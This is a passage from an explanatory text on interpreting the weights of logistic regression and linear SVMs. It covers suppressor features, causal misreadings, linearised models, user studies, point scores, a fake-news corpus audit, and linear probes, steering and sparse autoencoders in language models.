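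One example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, with smoking and age as controls. If the controls are well chosen, the weight for HIV describes its whole effect on the log-odds of stroke. The model holds HIV status fixed when it estimates the weight for smoking, so if smoking also affected the risk of infection, that weight would leave out any harm smoking does through HIV. Controls that are sufficient for one feature may also be insufficient for another. For example, an unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke can bias the weight for smoking even when the weight for HIV is unbiased.

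The same thing can happen in the loan model. Suppose losing a job directly adds 0.3 to a borrower's log-odds of default and also causes one more missed payment, which adds 0.8. A model that includes both job loss and missed payments gives job loss a weight of 0.3, or an odds ratio of 1.35. The full effect is 1.1, or an odds ratio of 3.0. A bank that used only the job-loss weight to estimate its losses from a wave of redundancies would get far too low a figure.

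A feature can also be a consequence of the outcome. In the diabetes model, glucose has a large positive weight because diabetes raises glucose, so bringing down one reading would improve the prediction without curing the patient. Breakfast is stranger still. A patient who falsely reports 60 grams instead of 30 gets a much lower predicted risk. If the patient really eats 30 more grams, glucose rises by 12, and the change in the log-odds is

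0.40 × 12 − 0.16 × 30 = 0

The weight describes how the model's output changes when one feature changes and all the others stay fixed, but eating breakfast also changes glucose. Haufe and colleagues therefore warn against treating advice on how to change a model's decision as advice on how to change the outcome. For example, an applicant may be able to get a loan by changing a feature that has no effect on whether they can repay it.

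### Linear SVMs share most of these problems

Using hinge loss does not prevent suppressors from receiving weight. In Haufe's example with two normally distributed classes, the weights of a linear SVM also approach the ratio of 1 to 2 in large samples. Recursive feature elimination would tend to keep such a suppressor, which is correct if the aim is accuracy. But a biologist who treated the remaining genes as possible causes of a disease could waste time on a gene that only cancels noise.

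Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, think the danger is smaller than Haufe's examples suggest, because those examples have weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient, divided the recordings at random into two conditions, and added a signal to some electrodes in one condition. They then trained linear SVMs while varying the strength of the signal and the number of electrodes that contained it. Electrodes without the added signal ranked too high only when the signal was weak, and they seldom reached the top ten. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, mostly when the signal was strong.

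These results are reassuring for strong signals, but they come from one patient. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary the correlations between electrodes, which create suppressors. They also admit it is hard to tell whether a real dataset is one of the safe cases.

The covariance remedy uses only the weights and the features, so it also works for SVMs. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to SVMs that classify brain scans, because correlations between features may affect the original weights. Overlapping features cause the same problem in SVMs as in logistic regression, since the L1 and L2 penalties divide the weight among them in the same way. Readers can also mistake a weight for a causal effect whichever loss the model was trained with.

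An SVM has no odds ratios unless someone scales its scores, but its weights can change even more when the model gains an unrelated feature. With missed payments as the only feature, the average risks are 0.35 and 0.65. Hinge loss is lowest at scores of −1 and +1, so the weight is 2. Adding employment status creates four groups, with risks of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The best scores are −1 for the safest group and +1 for the riskiest, while any score between −1 and +1 is equally good for the other two. The two weights must then add to 2, and a weak L2 penalty sets each to 1, which halves the weight for missed payments even though employment status is unrelated to them.

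Squared hinge loss avoids the problem in this example. Its best score is 2p − 1, where p is the probability, so a 0.30 rise in risk gives a weight of 0.6 whether or not the model includes employment status.

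## Can people work out a prediction from the weights?

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two properties that people tend to treat as one when they call linear models interpretable. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and weights in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step of the calculation has an intuitive explanation.

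A linear model can lack either property. Nobody can add up 7,129 products by hand, even if each of the 7,129 genes has a clear meaning. A model with two features is quick to calculate, but its weights mean little if each feature is a complicated blend of forty account ratios. Lipton therefore denies that linear models are intrinsically interpretable and asks anyone who claims they are to say which definition they mean. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used separate survey questions for the two properties. Some asked for a formula's output, and others asked how the formula behaves when one variable changes.

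### One weight, two outcomes

Dervovic and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two people, Alice and Bob, whose risks are 0.10 and 0.25. The model counts a risk of 0.5 or more as high. Both want to know what happens if a certain feature rises by one unit, and both learn that its weight is 1.61, or ln 5. They have to convert their risk to odds, multiply by 5 and convert back:

| | Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after |
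|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Bob | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.63 |

Bob becomes high-risk and Alice doesn't, which neither could have seen by looking at the weight.

### A straight line instead of a curve

Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the sigmoid with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. They call the result a linearised additive model:

p = 1/2 + z/(2α), cut off at 0 and 1, with α ≈ 2.6

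The value of α comes from finding the function made of three straight pieces with the smallest total squared distance from the sigmoid over all possible scores. The outer pieces must be flat at 0 and 1, because otherwise the total would be infinite. The sigmoid is symmetric, so the middle piece must pass through one half at a score of zero. Only its steepness is left to choose, and a numerical search gives α = 2.5996.

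The lender doesn't need to retrain anything. Dividing each weight by 2α, or about 5.2, gives the change in probability for one unit of the feature. Alice and Bob's weight of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so their risks rise to 0.41 and 0.56. In the loan model, a missed payment adds 0.15 for everyone whose risk stays between the two limits:

| Borrower | Logistic regression | Linearised model |
|---|---|---|
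| Our applicant | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Our applicant, one more missed payment | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Average borrower | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Average borrower, one more missed payment | 0.15 | 0.16 |

For the average borrower, one more missed payment adds about 0.075 to the predicted risk in the logistic model, so the linearised model doubles its effect. The line fits worst around risks of 7% and 93%, where it reaches its limits. It minimises the error over all possible scores, regardless of how borrowers are distributed, and many of this lender's borrowers are near the lower limit. A lender who explains decisions with the linearised weights should also make them with the linearised model, so that the explanation describes the model actually used.

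Risks below 7% become 0, and risks above 93% become 1. Dervovic and colleagues say this is unsuitable when the difference between, for example, 97% and 99.99% matters. They suggest stopping the line just short of 0 and 1, or using a larger α and accepting a worse fit. On data from the lending platform Lending Club, linearised versions of two more flexible additive models gave roughly 80% or more of cases a risk of exactly 0 or 1. As with isotonic regression, a single default among the cases with a predicted risk of 0 makes the log loss infinite.

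Across 24 datasets, linearising only slightly worsened performance on other measures. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, typically fell by 0.003 or less. Expected calibration error rose by about 0.005.

The small loss in AUC is unsurprising, because the line puts people in the same order as the sigmoid except where it rounds them to the same value. The comparison is also a weak test for plain logistic regression. Thirteen of the datasets are slices of the Lending Club data, and on twelve of those the model's AUC was below 0.57, where guessing scores 0.5, so it had little ranking ability to lose. The calibration result is harder to interpret, because most of the models had calibration errors of around 0.2 on most datasets even before linearising.

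### The survey of AI staff

Dervovic and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan Chase, to find out which version people handle better. They received 46 responses and analysed the 36 from people who had completed the training examples and answered enough questions.

Each respondent saw six scenarios. Each scenario described two models with two features each, a logistic regression labelled only "B" and its linearised version labelled only "A". It gave the models' constants and weights, the feature values and both outputs. One feature then changed, and the respondent had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and by about how much, choosing from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know".

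Respondents did better with the linearised model on both tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates was 3 to 16 percentage points for direction and 23 to 50 points for magnitude. When people were asked how much the logistic output would change, they most often answered "don't know", and few gave the right answer. Yet only 13 respondents said the linearised model was easier to reason about. One chose logistic regression, and the largest group chose neither.

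The gap for magnitude is too large to be due to chance, but some of it probably comes from the survey's design. Respondents never saw either model's formula. Multiplying the weight by the change in the feature is an obvious guess, and it gives the correct answer for the linearised model. To answer exactly for the logistic model, respondents had to recognise the sigmoid from a few training examples. They could use calculators but were advised to rely on intuition and not spend much time on calculations.

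The answer options favoured the linearised model too. In the first scenario, a feature with a linearised weight of 0.058 rises by 3.455, and the product, 0.20, matches one of the options. The logistic output rises by 0.126, from 0.088 to 0.214, so someone who worked this out correctly still had to round it to 0.1. The question about the linearised model also always came first. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), a study of 25 people, has a similar weakness because the questions about its own proposed type of model came first, and the paper includes a warning about this order.

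Dervovic and colleagues designed the alternative themselves and tested it on people at their own firm. A fairer survey would have printed both formulas, varied the order and included people outside the firm. It would also have included a logistic regression with a table for looking up probabilities, since the weights don't have to be published alone. The survey is still good evidence that AI professionals can't estimate changes in probability from bare logistic weights at a glance.

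### Adding up a whole model

Dervovic and colleagues gave respondents the model's first output and asked only about a change. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people could also calculate the first output. The paper's example is a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and argue about how it would change if some facts were different.

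The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on artificial data with two, three or five features. For the logistic regression, a worksheet showed what to multiply and add, and how to get the sigmoid from a search engine's calculator. Participants answered "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. They then predicted the answer if one feature changed slightly, with their earlier work in view but no blanks for a new calculation.

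| Model | First answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Slack and colleagues conclude that logistic regression is interpretable in this sense because people did better than chance on both tasks, which is a low standard. If everyone who couldn't do the first task guessed, only about 27% could do it, compared with 54% for the tree. Logistic regression was not clearly easier to calculate than the neural network, except when a feature changed.

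Decimals and negative numbers seem to have caused these mistakes. The sigmoid can't explain them, because the answer is "yes" whenever the total is at least zero, so people could have stopped after the addition. A linear SVM would have needed the same worksheet without its last step.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people using linear regression, which has no sigmoid. The models predicted the prices of New York apartments, so each weight was a sum of money, such as $350,000 per bathroom. Participants saw a model with either two or eight features, shown with its weights or as a black box. The models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

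People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature model with its weights were worst, behind even people who saw no weights. Eight weights in dollars were therefore already too many to help, and most credit models have more features and give their weights in log-odds.

Seeing the weights could also make people less critical of the model. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added the full value of every bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box. The difference disappeared when participants estimated the price themselves before seeing the model, or when a message pointed out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers had distracted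 people from the apartment itself. They suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them.

In Lipton's terms, these studies give little support to the claim that people can simulate a logistic regression, except perhaps when it has very few features. They give more support to a modest form of decomposability. People can usually tell from one weight which way the output will move, but not how far. A linear SVM shares this advantage, because the signs of its weights are just as easy to read.

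### Mistakes in print

Researchers with plenty of time also misread the size of an effect. *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (2025), a study of how people and language models perceive dementia, reports a logistic weight of 2.16 for disfluencies in speech. This is an odds ratio of 8.67, which the paper describes as making the label "Dementia" about nine times more likely than "Healthy". That would be true only if the two labels were equally likely without disfluencies. If the chance of "Dementia" without them were 10%, disfluencies would raise it to 49%, and "Healthy" would still be slightly more likely.

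*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a guide that recommends ordinal regression to researchers who study how people use computers, makes a similar mistake in its sample wording for reports. It describes an odds ratio of 0.303 as "70% less likely" to give a higher rating. But if the chance of a higher rating was 80% before, that odds ratio lowers it to 55%, which makes a higher rating only about 31% less likely.

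Correct information about a model doesn't guarantee that people can predict its answers, even when no odds ratios are involved. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) showed people which parts of a time series had been used by an artificial classifier, which followed a simple rule about the peaks and troughs in one region. Even when the explanations were entirely correct, only some participants learned to predict the classifier's answers well.

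Refused applicants often want to know what would have changed the decision, which is harder to work out. Our applicant's log-odds are −0.7, and the lender's probability threshold of 0.2 corresponds to log-odds of −1.39, so the applicant's log-odds would have to fall by 0.69. One fewer missed payment would be enough, as would a debt ratio about 17 percentage points lower or seven more years with the employer. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares rules with logistic regression weights, includes a similar task in which users have to change a feature so that the prediction changes.

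Backward questions, which ask what change would produce a given output, can also be hard for language models. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) gives a language model the printed form of a fitted model and asks it 43 kinds of quantitative question. For ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, the printed weights contain all the information needed to answer a backward question, but the language model finds this harder with printed weights than with some other formats.

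### Points and nomograms

Point scores make both forward and backward questions easier, because the reader only has to add whole numbers and look up the total in a table. A scorecard is one example. The loan model's weights are all multiples of 0.1, so multiplying them by 10 gives points without any loss:

- 8 points for each missed payment
- 4 points for each ten percentage points of debt
- −1 point for each year with the employer

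| Total points | 0 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 30 | 31 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 5% | 12% | 20% | 27% | 33% | 50% | 52% | 73% |

Our applicant has 16 + 12 − 5 = 23 points, or a risk of 33%. One more missed payment would bring the total to 31 points, or 52%. To get below the threshold, the applicant needs to lose 7 points, and the list shows how. *FasterRisk* (2022), which presents an algorithm for building such scores, notes that questions like this are often trivial to answer without a calculator. The table already includes the sigmoid's values, so nobody has to calculate them, and unlike the linearised model, it doesn't round a 5% risk to zero.

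A nomogram does the same job with a drawing. Each feature has a ruler marked with points, and a longer ruler means the feature can change the total more. The reader adds up the points and finds the total on a final line, where a second scale shows the probability. The marks on that scale are unevenly spaced because of the sigmoid. A nomogram can show fractions of a point, so it doesn't need rounded weights, but the reader has to read the scales carefully.

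Doctors, courts and lenders have adopted points for convenience. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) quotes medical researchers who concede that points are less precise than the regression formula but value being able to apply them from memory. Rounding the weights to very small whole numbers can lose a lot of precision. Suppose the lender gave 2 points for a missed payment and 1 for each ten points of debt. A year with the employer would then be worth −0.25 points, which rounds to zero, so the score would ignore length of employment, the feature with the largest standardised weight. Counting employment in decades would avoid this.

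*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field's open problems, describes rounding logistic weights as the easiest way to get whole numbers. Rounding often gives poor scores, and finding the best possible scores is computationally hard, so FasterRisk searches for whole-number weights that fit the data well. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) argues that binning regression coefficients into points loses information and makes predictions less accurate, so it models the score directly as a set of decision rules.

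Interactive displays are another option. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) cites an experiment on a university admissions system in which interactive explanations improved people's measured understanding of the algorithm. For the loan model, an applicant could answer most of the questions in these studies by moving a slider on a web page that recalculated the risk.

There is less evidence on whether points help people reason correctly about a logistic model. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) asked 18 clinicians from six countries to compare two kinds of point score for bedside use, without telling them which method had produced each. This measures what clinicians would be willing to use, but people's opinions of a model can be a poor guide to how well they perform with it. In Dervovic and colleagues' survey, most people didn't say the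 linearised model was easier, even though they did far better with it.

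## What have these readings shown about datasets and language models?

Researchers also train linear classifiers to find out what a dataset or a neural network contains. They don't need the predictions, because the cases already have labels. Verma audited a fake-news corpus this way and chose logistic regression as the main tool for the usual two reasons: its weights are directly interpretable, and its sigmoid "yields calibrated scores".

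### Auditing a fake-news corpus

The corpus contains 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers often exceed 99% accuracy on it, and Verma asked whether they detect false claims or recognise the publisher.

One problem with the dataset can be found without reading any weights. Every article has a subject label, and no label occurs in both classes, so a classifier that uses only the label makes no mistakes. Verma therefore removed the labels, along with duplicate articles and the word "Reuters", which appeared in 99% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones.

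Verma turned the remaining text into 50,000 features, one for each common word or pair of adjacent words. A feature's value increases with how often the word occurs in the article and decreases with how many articles contain it. Four linear classifiers used these features, and Verma compared them by their F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flagged articles that are fake and recall is the share of fake articles that the classifier flags. The linear SVM, which used the squared hinge loss, scored 0.990 on test articles and logistic regression 0.981. The other two classifiers scored 0.991 and 0.956.

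The largest logistic weights belong to words that reflect house style. "Said", the names of weekdays and "factbox" count as evidence that an article is real, while "video", "watch", "featured image" and "Getty Images" count as evidence that it is fake. Reuters reporters attribute statements and name the day, and the flagged websites embed videos and credit photographs. These habits have little to do with whether a story is true. Inspecting the weights shows that the classifier relies on them, which its F1 of 0.981 could not have shown.

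It would be easy to conclude that the classifier depends on these few words. Verma tested this by deleting the words with the largest weights and training the model again:

| Words deleted | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.966 | 0.960 | 0.938 | 0.926 |

Thousands of other words reflect the same house styles, so retraining without a given word shifts its weight onto them, much as happened with duplicate genes. The weights correctly describe one fitted model, but they don't show how much worse a new model would perform without that word. Verma concludes that filtering out words cannot repair the corpus.

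The list of words and the deletion test use only the sign and size of the weights. The linear SVM could also have supplied these, and it was more accurate.

### New topics and rarer fakes

Verma also trained the classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. For example, the real articles in the training data came from the politics section, and those in the test data came from world news. Logistic regression's F1 fell to 0.700, and the linear SVM's fell to 0.806.

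The share of fake articles in the test data also changed, from 46% in the ordinary test to 12%. This lowers F1 even if the classifier is just as good at recognising each kind of article, because there are now more real articles to cause false alarms. The precision and recall that Verma reports imply that logistic regression flagged 0.8% of the real articles in the ordinary test and 10% of those on new topics. With these error rates, one can calculate what each change would have done on its own:

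| F1 of logistic regression | 46% fake | 12% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on familiar topics | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Error rates on new topics | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Verma attributes most of the fall to the changed share and a badly placed threshold, because F1 returns to 0.91 when the share is restored to 46%. But if the error rates had stayed the same, the changed share would have lowered F1 by only about two points. Most of the fall comes from the changes in the share and the error rates together, since a false-alarm rate of 10% lowers F1 much more when real articles outnumber fake ones by seven to one.

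The threshold was also a problem. By Verma's counts, about 60% of the training articles in this experiment were fake, so a base-rate correction would have raised the threshold well above one half. The best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 0.84.

Verma assumed that the probabilities were calibrated without measuring it, and the paper reports no reliability diagram or calibration error. The closest thing to a check is the search for the best threshold. In the ordinary test, changing the threshold could raise F1 only from 0.981 to 0.984, so one half was a reasonable threshold, but this doesn't test the other probabilities. On new topics, Verma takes the larger gap between 0.70 and 0.84 as a sign of miscalibration. The solver also penalises the constant, so even the balance property need not hold exactly.

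A last test supports what the weights suggested. Verma applied the classifiers to 1,267 short political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, and its accuracy was below the 56% achieved by calling every claim real.

Verma repeated the audit with DistilBERT, a neural network with about 66 million parameters. Its F1 was 0.999 on the ordinary test but 0.26 on new topics. DistilBERT has no single weight for "said" or "video", so nobody could have spotted the problem by reading a list of word weights.

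### Linear probes

To study what a neural network has learned, researchers often train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. A language model computes thousands of activations in every layer for each word or part of a word. If the probe can predict some property of the text from them, the activations must contain information about that property.

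*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to test whether language models distinguish what is grammatical from what is merely likely. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people make this mistake so often that a language model may give the sentence a higher probability than a long, unusual sentence with no mistakes.

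Researchers took 50,000 sentences from books and a standard text collection and made a damaged copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained an L2-penalised logistic regression to tell the originals from the copies, using the activations at each sentence's last token. They did this for six language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

The probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the language models' probabilities on three English test sets with more natural mistakes. Probes trained only on English also worked in other languages. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe had an AUC of 0.83 for Swedish and 0.67 for Chinese, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for the model's probabilities. But the probabilities were better at separating plausible from implausible sentences when both were grammatical. The probe therefore seems to measure something closer to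 grammar than to likelihood, even though the mistakes in its training examples were crude.

### A direction instead of a list

The weights of such a probe don't form a readable list because its inputs are activations, and the 1,207th activation in a layer usually doesn't have a meaning the way "missed payments" does. Many activations respond to several unrelated things.

A probe's individual weights depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating the axes makes each new coordinate a blend of the old ones. If the weights rotate in the same way as the activations, the score w·x and the L2 penalty stay the same, so the probe makes the same predictions with different weights. In two dimensions, a 45-degree rotation turns weights of 1 and 0 into 0.71 and 0.71, so one important coordinate becomes two equally important ones. This is true of both linear SVMs and logistic regression.

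The direction of the weight vector relative to the activations stays the same after the rotation. A probe's score measures how far a sentence's activations extend in that direction. Researchers can compare this direction with others, or add it to the activations and observe how the model's output changes.

The L1 penalty depends on the axes. In the two-dimensional example, the rotation raises it from 1 to 1.41. The penalty therefore makes sense only if the individual activations, often called neurons, are meaningful units. Wang and colleagues used it to test whether a few neurons contain the information about grammar. They combined the neurons from all layers, increased the L1 penalty until only a small fraction had non-zero weights, and trained an L2-penalised probe on those neurons.

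The probes worked well even with 0.01% of the neurons, or about ten. Randomly chosen sets of the same size also did better than one might expect, though the selected neurons did better, especially when the sets were very small. It would therefore be wrong to call the selected neurons the grammar neurons. As with the words in the fake-news corpus, the information is spread widely, and a short list of large weights shows only one of many sufficient sets of features.

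### Two ways to find a direction

There is a simpler way to get a direction, which is to subtract the average activations of one class from those of the other. This difference of means is generally not the direction that logistic regression finds. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best logistic weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages. The two directions agree if the features are uncorrelated within each class and have equal variances.

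In the diabetes model, the difference of means is 40 for glucose and 0 for carbohydrates, but the logistic weights are 0.40 and −0.16 because breakfast is a suppressor. Multiplying the weights by Σ gives the difference of means, so it points in the same direction as Haufe's activation pattern. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the same relationship to explain why the best direction for reading a property from a language model may not be the best for changing the model's behaviour.

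Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Braun (2025) studied it in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. One question offers a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week. Braun recorded the activations after each of the two answers, averaged them separately over many questions, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering direction.

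Steering usually had the intended effect on average, but in about a third of cases it made the desired answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering worked better when the two classes were further apart along the difference of means, relative to the spread within each class.

Braun also trained logistic regressions on the same activations. For datasets where steering worked poorly, the classes often overlapped along the difference of means but hardly at all along the logistic direction. This is weak evidence that logistic regression found a hidden representation of the behaviour, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 examples used to train each classifier. Each layer of this model has 4,096 activations, and with that many features, perfect separation of the training examples is almost guaranteed even for random labels. Held-out examples would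 have been a better test.

Braun did not steer along the logistic direction, so the study doesn't show which direction would have worked better. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction for the correctness of answers to 200 questions, using partial least squares, a method whose first component points along the difference of means. On other questions, steering along this direction from one end of the range to the other shifted the result by 9.1 percentage points. The shift was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction at right angles to the learned one, and neither differs clearly from zero. The learned direction therefore has some influence on the model's output, which a probe's accuracy alone could not have shown.

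### Features with names

Another approach is to replace the activations with features that people can name. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts activations x into a much longer list of features z and then tries to reconstruct x from them:

z = the largest entries of max(0, W₁x + b₁), with the rest set to zero

reconstruction = W₂z + b₂

Only a few features can be active at once, so each tends to respond to something more specific than a neuron does. A logistic regression on these features has the usual score, Σ v_k z_k plus a constant, and most of the terms are zero.

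Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, tried this with p-IgGen, a language model trained on antibodies, which are proteins. The model treats an antibody's sequence of amino acids like a text. Their autoencoder had 32 times as many features as the layer had neurons, but at most 32 were active for each amino acid. Checking one prediction therefore requires looking at no more than 32 contributions for each class.

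The conversion did not reduce accuracy. Logistic regression identified which region of the antibody an amino acid belonged to with 99% accuracy from the new features and 98% from the original neurons. To interpret the model, Haque and colleagues took the 500 features with the largest positive weights. They then tested how well each feature predicted the property on its own, which guards against suppressors, and counted it as interpretable only if its F1 was at least 0.2 higher than that of always answering "yes".

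Some features were easy to recognise. One was active almost only in CDRH3, a region that helps an antibody bind to its target, while the best single neuron for that region was active throughout the sequence. A weight on such a feature can again be read as meaning that the region counts towards the class.

But the names were a less reliable guide to what the model does. Haque and colleagues increased features associated with a gene called IGHJ4, expecting the model to generate more antibodies that use it, but the proportion did not reliably rise. They found that some of these features only mark positions that vary little between antibodies. They also mention that autoencoders can split one concept over several features. The weight is then divided too, as it is between overlapping features in a credit model.

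A second type of autoencoder, which puts the most general features first, gave better control over the generated antibodies. Increasing one feature associated with IGHJ4 made the gene more common in them, and increasing another, which had a strongly negative logistic weight, made it rarer. However, these features were active over larger parts of the sequence and were harder to interpret than those of the first autoencoder.

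### Are a probe's probabilities meaningful?

Many probe studies don't need probabilities. Wang and colleagues evaluated their probes by AUC and by how often the grammatical sentence of a pair got the higher score. Both measures depend only on how the sentences are ranked, so a linear SVM's scores would have served just as well. The training labels distinguish original sentences from damaged ones, so even a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.9 would mean only that 90% of the sentences given that score are originals, in a dataset where about half are damaged.

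When a study does use the probabilities, having more activations than examples is a problem. Braun's experiments had four times as many activations as examples, so an unpenalised probe would be badly overconfident. Researchers can use held-out data to correct the probabilities.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used such a correction. They trained probes on 12 language models to classify statements as true, false or neither. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. For the "neither" class, they used statements about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk.

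Their main probe is a maximum-margin classifier, like an SVM. It computes a score for each class at every token of a statement and keeps the highest one, which gives three scores r₁, r₂ and r₃. These have no probabilistic meaning, so Dies and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with three classes to the scores of held-out statements:

probability of class k = exp(β_k·r + b_k) / (sum of the same expression over all classes)

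This is Platt scaling for three classes, except that each probability can depend on all three scores. It has only 12 numbers to fit, three multipliers and a constant for each class. The statements about cities provided 1,398 held-out examples for fitting them. The probe itself had 3,999 training statements, fewer than the 8,192 activations per layer in the largest models. The corrected probabilities can therefore be far more reliable than those taken directly from a classifier with thousands of weights.

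Dies and colleagues also calibrated an ordinary linear SVM, which uses only the last token's activations. As in the two-class case, the result is a logistic model, with those activations as its features. Calibrating the main probe doesn't produce such a model, because choosing the highest-scoring token is not a linear operation.

They needed probabilities to measure what they call the stability of a belief. For each statement the probe classified as true, they estimated its probability given each of many other statements. Stability is the share of these conditional probabilities that stay above a threshold. The SVM probe gave broadly the same results as the main probe. A probe based on differences of means gave weaker results, even though it was calibrated in the same way.

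To test whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers asked the language models about pairs of statements with similar probabilities but different stability, then questioned the answers three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, confidence in the first answer changed more for the less stable statements. The evidence is only suggestive, because the 95% confidence interval for this difference was entirely above zero in just 11 combinations.

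Dies and colleagues warn against treating the probe's probabilities as the language model's credence, meaning its degree of confidence that a statement is true. Calibration uses the statements' actual truth as labels, so a calibrated 0.8 means that about 80% of the statements given that value are true. This doesn't show that the language model is 80% confident in each of them. Calibration also doesn't determine a single correct probability for each statement, since a probe that gave every statement the overall proportion of true statements would be calibrated too.

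The probabilities also broke the rules that a consistent set of credences would follow, such as limits on how probable one statement can be given another. At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements satisfied these rules exactly, although the typical correction needed was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the topic. In the behavioural experiment, the researchers had to leave out pairs for which a model's first answer contradicted the probe's classification.
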